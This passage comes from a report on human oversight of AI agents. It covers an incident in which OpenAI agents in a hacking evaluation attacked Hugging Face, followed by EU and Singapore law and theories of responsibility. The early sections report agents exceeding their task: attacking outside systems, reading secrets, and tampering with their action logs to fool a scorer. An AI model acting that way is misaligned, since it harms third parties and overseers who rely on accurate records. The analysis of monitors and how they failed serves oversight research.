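That period is about 125 hours, so the board received an average of 560 items an hour. If a person needs half a minute for each, reading everything as it arrives takes 280 minutes of work an hour, which means nearly five people reading at once. Covering a full day in eight-hour shifts takes 14 people, assuming no breaks. Half a minute may be optimistic, since one message that METR reproduces is a long chain of abbreviations and task names joined by underscores.

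But an overseer did not have to read them all. OpenAI meant these agents to be isolated from each other, so a single message was proof that something had gone wrong. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the items concerned the attack. A person who understood the items could then have found the attack in five minutes by reading ten at random, since the chance that all ten would concern something else was 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

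The volume therefore does little to excuse the failure. OpenAI had monitors that examined agents' chain of thought (their written reasoning), but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs such as these. The alerts that did reach people came from tools that watch networks and accounts. These can show that a program is scanning the network, for example, without showing why. The agents' reasoning was far more explicit. METR found agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

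Overseers with little time could also have focused on the tasks that no model has ever solved. ExploitGym has 198 of these among its 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a given solved one. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but an evaluation team could keep a list of unsolved tasks in advance.

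#### Reading afterwards

Understanding the attack took far more attention than noticing it would have. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining some 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If they had divided the transcripts and worked ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

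Hugging Face had a similar problem with a log of more than 17,000 events. At half a minute per event, one person would have needed nearly 18 working days to read it, while AI tools analyzed it in hours. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. A company that relies on AI to watch its agents should check beforehand whether the tool will accept the material.

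The transcripts may not be entirely accurate, because agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and the two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each one covers. Until that is settled, a log that the agent cannot write to is better evidence than a transcript of its commands.

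METR also had reasons to be tactful. It took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and METR admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI.

### An Australian portal

Hugging Face found its intruder within days and publicly disclosed the intrusion. The delay was much longer after an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

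The report came 84 days after the access. At least 44 of those days passed before August began. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to inform the government, depending on when in August it knew.

Any account of supervision should include the reporting delay, even though it comes after the agent has acted. The operator of a portal can close the account, check what the agent saw and warn the people affected only once it knows what happened. If only the company running the agent has noticed, the operator can't respond until that company decides to report it. An internal dashboard is therefore not enough for someone who monitors agents. She also needs to know whom to call outside her organisation and how soon.

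### A maintainer who said no

The outcome was different in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, when an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. The maintainer was in the loop because maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a shared software project. The rejected code never entered the project, so there was nothing to halt or repair.

A weekend away by the maintainer would have delayed the code, but the agents at Hugging Face needed nobody's approval, so a quiet weekend helped them.

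However, one refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers catch dangerous changes, and Anthropic's testers also refused some dangerous commands. Maintainers should be more careful than those testers because they usually know the project and have a reputation to protect, but a single case can't establish how much more careful they are. Their review also protects only against changes that go through them, and an agent that already has a stolen password can bypass it.

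### How far the incidents count against supervised autonomy

The attack on Hugging Face happened under unusual conditions. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. It was working with reduced safeguards on a hacking test that included some impossible tasks. In follow-up experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. The company also says that the automatic reviewer in its coding product, the kind of check that has replaced many approvals in Claude Code, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company concerned, which already knew what to look for. Still, the incident does not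 show how agents typically behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call staff and the power to end any run, which many organisations would call a human on the loop. But nobody was following the agents' messages or reasoning, so a defender of on-the-loop supervision can fairly argue that the agents had hardly any, and that the case shows what happens when the monitor is missing. The incident still limits the claim that monitoring allows scale. A company can run thousands of agents under a few people only if the record of what the agents do is connected to an alarm and the people who receive the alarm are expected to act on it.

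Yue's case limits it in the opposite way. She was watching a single agent in private use, and having only one to supervise did not help her.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main response was to extend its monitoring of agents' reasoning. The monitoring now covers training and evaluation of its most advanced models as well as internal coding, and OpenAI aims to include every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. They are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

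A second rule deals with the kind of decision that went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. In Baum and Laux's terms, an alert now turns that switch into a gate, because a flagged run stops unless somebody clears it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, which would help when the overseer is asleep or on holiday.

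The rule would have required a pause in June and again on 19 July. The June alert was genuine, so no one could have shown that it was false. On 19 July, even if the notification and the decision had each taken a full half hour, the pause would have been due by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the 956 secrets. Staff might not have followed the rule, however. It also would not have prevented the hasty restart of 7 July, though OpenAI plans to specify who may approve a restart.

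OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But detecting an attack is easier after studying it, and the next attack may look different.

How much the monitor disrupts work depends on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI does not publish. Suppose the company runs 50,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Investigating those 50 false alarms for half an hour each would take 25 hours a day, or about three full-time people. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100, the work would take about 31 people, and research would keep stopping for no reason. Staff would soon develop alarm fatigue and clear alerts quickly, much as people with approval fatigue approve requests quickly.

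Stopping the models for good was also slow. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the internal model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after responders stopped the first runs, it shut down one more version from the same family that it had overlooked because hardly anyone used it. OpenAI is now building a tool that finds and stops evaluations by type of task or agent.

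When OpenAI published its report in late August 2026, that tool and the automatic shutdown were still in development. ExploitGym had stayed off since the July shutdown, and OpenAI was allowing models back into use on a case-by-case basis, with staff review and tighter limits on their network access.

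## What the law asks of overseers, and who answers for harm

When OpenAI's on-call staff let a run of agents continue despite an alert on 27 June 2026, they did not know that agents in the same kind of evaluation would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. How much of the attack they should answer for is a hard question. The claim that a human in the loop secures responsibility makes it look easy. Written out, the claim is a short argument:

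1. A person is responsible for a harm if she knew, or could have known, what was about to happen and had the power to prevent it.
2. A person who has to approve an agent's action has that knowledge and that power.
3. Therefore, the approver is responsible for the harm that the action causes.

The first premise is fairly safe, because philosophers have tied responsibility to knowledge and control since Aristotle. The premise about approvers is doubtful, yet people often treat oversight as a source of accountability. In *Better together*, a study of the EU's AI Act, Corrêa finds this idea in the academic literature, where assigning oversight to natural persons is considered one way oversight can make AI fairer.

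Laws can make the premise about approvers more accurate by requiring companies to give overseers information and power. They can also place duties on someone other than the approver.

### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system's use matters more than its technology. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that a chatbot that answers employees' general questions is treated differently from a system that ranks job applicants. An agent that pays invoices or edits code would therefore usually fall outside the high-risk rules, but the rules are still a useful standard for it because they describe an overseer's job in unusual detail.

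The description is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
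- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three items are about knowledge and the last two about control. Someone has to build both into the system or tell the organisation using it how to supply them, because the Act doesn't assume that giving an overseer a button to press provides either.

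Article 14 is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name, but the duty it attaches to the bias is mild. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of it, and awareness may not change much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security problems with agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require anyone to test them with planted errors. A regulator who wanted such tests could point to the requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but a provider could reply that a warning in the manual meets the duty on bias.

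Making a system halt "in a safe state" is harder than giving it a stop button, because the provider has to consider where the system will be when it halts as well as how to halt it. Summer Yue could stop her email agent only by running to another machine, and the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco obstructed emergency crews.

#### A gate or a switch

Article 14 generally permits either arrangement. A recruiter who must confirm each rejection before it is sent is in the loop, and can disregard the system's output. A recruiter who watches the system send rejections, and can reverse them or stop the system, is on the loop. Both can have the abilities the article lists. The article requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and leaves the choice to the companies.

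The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as the use of cameras to match faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, the rule has a large exemption for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which applies where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

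How much a second person adds depends on how often both make the same mistake. If each catches a share c of the false matches and their errors are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − c)².

If each person caught 54%, the rate participants achieved when checking an agent's finished answers, two people working independently would catch 79%. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, they would catch 25%. These rates come from very different tasks, so they only illustrate the formula. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may be misled by the same resemblance, in which case the second adds less. The rule requires a separate check, but the Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

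### What the deployer owes the overseer

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (organisations that use an AI system) of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording.

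"Support" could turn out to be the most important word for people who approve things all day. An overseer can be competent, trained and fully authorized to say no, yet have an employer who gives her only ten seconds per case. "Support" can reasonably be read to include time, but courts have not settled this because the duty does not apply yet.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. These duties matter most for on-the-loop supervision because they concern what happens after an overseer notices a problem.

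Articles 14 and 26 put duties on providers and deployers, not on the overseer, so they offer little support for concluding that the approver answers for harm. Still, IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that how closely a person followed the instructions will matter if a system causes harm and someone questions compliance. A company defending itself would therefore have a motive to show that the overseer ignored her instructions, while she would have a motive to show that nobody could have followed them at the pace required.

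The paperwork may not help much in such a dispute. IAPP reports that companies asked to document their oversight point to an organisational chart, which identifies the overseer but doesn't show whether she had training, authority or time.

The Act mostly governs what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Whether a victim gets compensation, and from whom, depends mainly on other law, such as national rules on negligence and contract. Utah also left liability for wrong prescription renewals to this kind of law.

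#### The dates

The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, and postponed both. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, these are the new dates:

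| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including by AI, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

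The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person. If an employee signs every refusal, the company can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply. European data-protection authorities anticipated this argument in guidelines they revised in 2018, saying that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

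The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way of avoiding the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

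The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It noted that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* recounts the court's reasoning that if only the bank's final act counted, companies could get around Article 22 and people would lose protection.

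The German court that referred the case had explained how that loss would happen. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If SCHUFA was right that it decided nothing, it would not have had to give that information. The bank could not have given it, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. This is a serious problem for the premise about approvers, because the bank had the final say but lacked the knowledge to explain the decision.

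Under the judgment, how much the outcome depends on the machine matters more than who gives the final approval. The judgment leaves open how carefully an employee must review a machine's recommendation. Usually agreeing with an AI system does not in itself make someone a rubber stamp, since people should usually agree with a system that is usually right. Suppose an agent recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications. If staff sign 997 of the refusals after a few seconds each, the bank will struggle to argue that people made these decisions. If they look at each applicant's circumstances and overturn 200, it has a much better case. A court would presumably also consider what the staff could see and whether managers penalised them for disagreeing.

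Article 22 has exceptions, including when an automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the company must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The human steps in after the machine has decided, a corrective role that Baum and Laux compare to a switch. But the applicant has to flip the switch, and she can do so only if she knows that a machine decided and has the energy to object.

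The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. A draft compromise among the member states' governments appears to have removed them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

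### Checkpoints and duties in Singapore

Singapore's framework for agents is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It is more specific than the AI Act about when a person should approve an agent's actions. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, which it says include deleting data permanently, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

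Read literally, this list would require a person to approve every payment. The invoice company's agent prepares 1,000 transfers a day, so its clerks would go back to clicking through prompts. IMDA allows a narrower reading, because it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. But a company that reads the list more cautiously will ask for more approvals, and each one will get less attention.

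IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. One of its examples is Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which explains complicated commands in ordinary language. For a command that copies a database, it gives the copy's name and explains that the original will not change. This could help a developer understand what she is approving far better than the raw command would. She would still depend on the explanation being true, and IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe what it does.

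The framework also advises organisations to block an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable, and it recommends that overseers have expertise in the work they judge. Someone who has an agent write software because she cannot program may be unable to tell whether the code is sound, however long she looks at it.

#### Who has which duty

IMDA goes further than the AI Act in saying that both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. It spreads the duties across many roles.

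| Role | AI Act, high-risk systems | IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or provider | Builds in the means of oversight, or specifies measures for the deployer | Accepts duties by contract, for example on security and performance |
| Deployer | Assigns suitable overseers, supports them, monitors the system and reports incidents | Sets permitted uses and limits, tests and monitors agents, trains users |
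| Overseer or user | No duty of her own in Articles 14 and 26 | Uses agents responsibly, attends training and reports problems |

At the professional-services firm PwC Singapore, for example, agents draft sections of internal reports, and the staff who use a draft must check its accuracy and completeness. A separate "use case owner" answers for whether the application is used responsibly and has appropriate human oversight. The team that built the agents maintains them and monitors changes in the underlying model, and another team advises on risks.

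A reviewer who misses a wrong figure in a report should have to explain the mistake, but if reviewers miss wrong figures every week, the use case owner should have to explain why. The argument that approving an action makes someone responsible for it misses this distinction because it deals with only one action at a time. A weak approval step is a fault in how the review is set up, which the reviewer usually has no power to change.

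IMDA also recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. This would help investigators find the responsible organisation after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, as long as the agent cannot get someone else's credentials.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal for banks, on 3 July 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry white paper, so it proposes practices but does not require them. Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. It sets out how, before an agent's action takes effect, a bank can authorise the action, trigger human review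 and record the decision.

SAFR does not expect a person to review everything. FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* explains that agents work too fast for hands-on oversight to be practical. MAS's guidelines on AI risk also urge banks to apply controls in proportion to the risk, according to The Business Times. Record-keeping is therefore separable from human approval, since a bank under SAFR could have a complete record of authorised payments even if people had approved only a few of them.

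### Whether approval gives knowledge and control

Three lines of academic work bear on the premise that approvers have knowledge and control. They disagree with it for different reasons.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and received much of the blame.

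An approval prompt that shows a supplier's name but hides a changed account number can mislead in the same way as that light. The person sees that the agent has matched an invoice and assumes that the payment is right. The remote assistant who gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin may have been in the same position, depending on what Waymo's screen showed. Elish's concept gives a reason to examine what an operator could see and do before deciding how much blame she deserves. It does not clear every operator, because some are careless despite having good information and enough time.

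Ben Green's objection to human oversight policies applies even where nobody is looking for a scapegoat. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand meaningful human input. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because a human appears to be in charge, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line officials.

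Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. His evidence comes largely from algorithms that advise officials, such as scores for the risk of reoffending, rather than from agents that act. Permission prompts fit his diagnosis well, given how few dangerous commands testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. One objection is that agencies rarely have such evidence about people working without algorithms either, so his test could block an improvement. Comparing error rates with and without the algorithm would answer that objection, but it would require a trial.

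Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach the problem from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for saying that people control a system in a way that supports responsibility:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

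A payment system meets the tracking condition, at least in part, if it stops when there is good reason not to pay, such as an unconfirmed change of bank details. It meets the tracing condition if, say, the head of finance knows how the agent can be deceived and accepts responsibility for the result.

Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions. A clerk can approve every payment even when the system does not respond to the reasons that matter and nobody in the company understands it. Jarred Sumner did not read most of the million lines in the Bun port, but he has a better claim to meaningful control than many people who approve every command, because he understood the procedure, designed the checks and publicly took charge of the result.

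The conditions are demanding and hard to measure. In a large organisation, the necessary understanding may be spread over an engineer, a manager and an outside vendor, none of whom has enough of it. Tracing then fails, and under the theory nobody had meaningful control. That doesn't help a victim who wants to know whom to sue, but it does show that the company needs to give one person enough understanding and authority before it switches the agent on.

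### The case for a named approver

An approval checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there, as The Business Times piece points out. Someone whose name is on a payment has a reason to be careful, and the name gives an investigator somewhere to start.

The effect on her care can be estimated. Suppose that a wrong payment costs the approver as much, in trouble and embarrassment, as B minutes of extra work. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, d the increase in her chance of catching the error if she reads carefully, and t the minutes that this takes. If blame is her only motive, she will read when

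p × d × B > t.

If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, reading gives an even chance of catching it, and each payment takes two minutes to read, B has to be more than 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. Fear of a formal warning might well be worth that much. If the agent improves and only one payment in 10,000 is wrong, B rises to about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work. The blame needed to keep her reading therefore grows as the agent improves, and at some point it would be out of all proportion to missing a line on a screen. When the prompt leaves out the fact she needs, d is zero and no amount of blame helps.

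Real people also have better motives than fear of blame, such as professional pride. And if the clerk takes the blame for each fraudulent payment, her employer has less reason to pay for a better prompt or a second clerk, though these would prevent more fraud than her fear does.

A log that stores only a name and a time shows who approved an action. If it also stored what the screen displayed, how long the approver looked at it and how many prompts came before it, it would show whether she had a fair chance to judge the action. Such a log could be used as evidence that an approver was careless, or that she was overloaded. A company can get most of the benefits of a log without requiring approvals, by naming an owner for each agent and recording every action the agent takes. The need for a record is therefore a stronger reason to name a responsible person than to require her approval.

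### A payment approved after 200 prompts

The invoice company's clerk has approved 200 payments since the morning. The next prompt is for €40,000 to a regular supplier. A fraudster has emailed the agent new bank details in the supplier's name, and the agent has accepted them. The prompt shows the name, amount and account number, but not that the number is new. The clerk could check it against the supplier's file in two minutes, but she approves the payment after four seconds and the money is lost.

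Her employer allows two hours a day for approvals. At two minutes each, the 200 earlier payments would have taken six hours and 40 minutes to check, so she had time for only 60. She could have checked any payment on the list, but not all of them, and nothing distinguished this one from the others.

The fraudster is the main culprit on every view. The views differ on who else has to answer:

| View | Who answers | Reason |
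|---|---|---|
| The approver is responsible | The clerk | She could have opened the file and refused |
| Elish | Mainly the company and the agent's maker | They controlled the prompt and the workload, and blaming her would protect them |
| Green | The managers who introduced the approval step | They relied on it without evidence that it stops fraud |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Whoever understood the agent's weakness and accepted responsibility for it, if there was such a person | The system did not respond to the changed account, and the clerk may not have known that an email could change it |
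| The named approver as an incentive | The clerk to some extent, and the company for the conditions | Her name encourages care, but only where care could have worked |

The AI Act would probably not apply, since paying suppliers is not among its high-risk uses. Even so, by the standard of Article 26, the clerk had the authority to refuse but hardly enough support to use it. IMDA would hold both her and the company accountable, and its advice on unusual behaviour suggests that a changed account number should have triggered a separate check.

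Most of the responsibility should fairly fall on the company, which set the two hours, accepted the prompt and could have tested the arrangement with a planted fraud. The agent's maker has a share if it let an email overwrite bank details without telling its customers. The clerk's share is small, but it may not be zero if she noticed weeks earlier that she could not read the payments and told nobody, because her managers may not have seen the danger.

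A few changes to the facts would move the responsibility to her. Suppose she gets ten prompts a day, and this one includes a warning that the account number changed yesterday and that nobody has confirmed it with the supplier. She has been trained on this type of fraud, but she clicks "approve" because it is nearly time for lunch. She then has the knowledge and control that the argument requires, and the company can reasonably ask her to explain herself, though it still owes the supplier €40,000.
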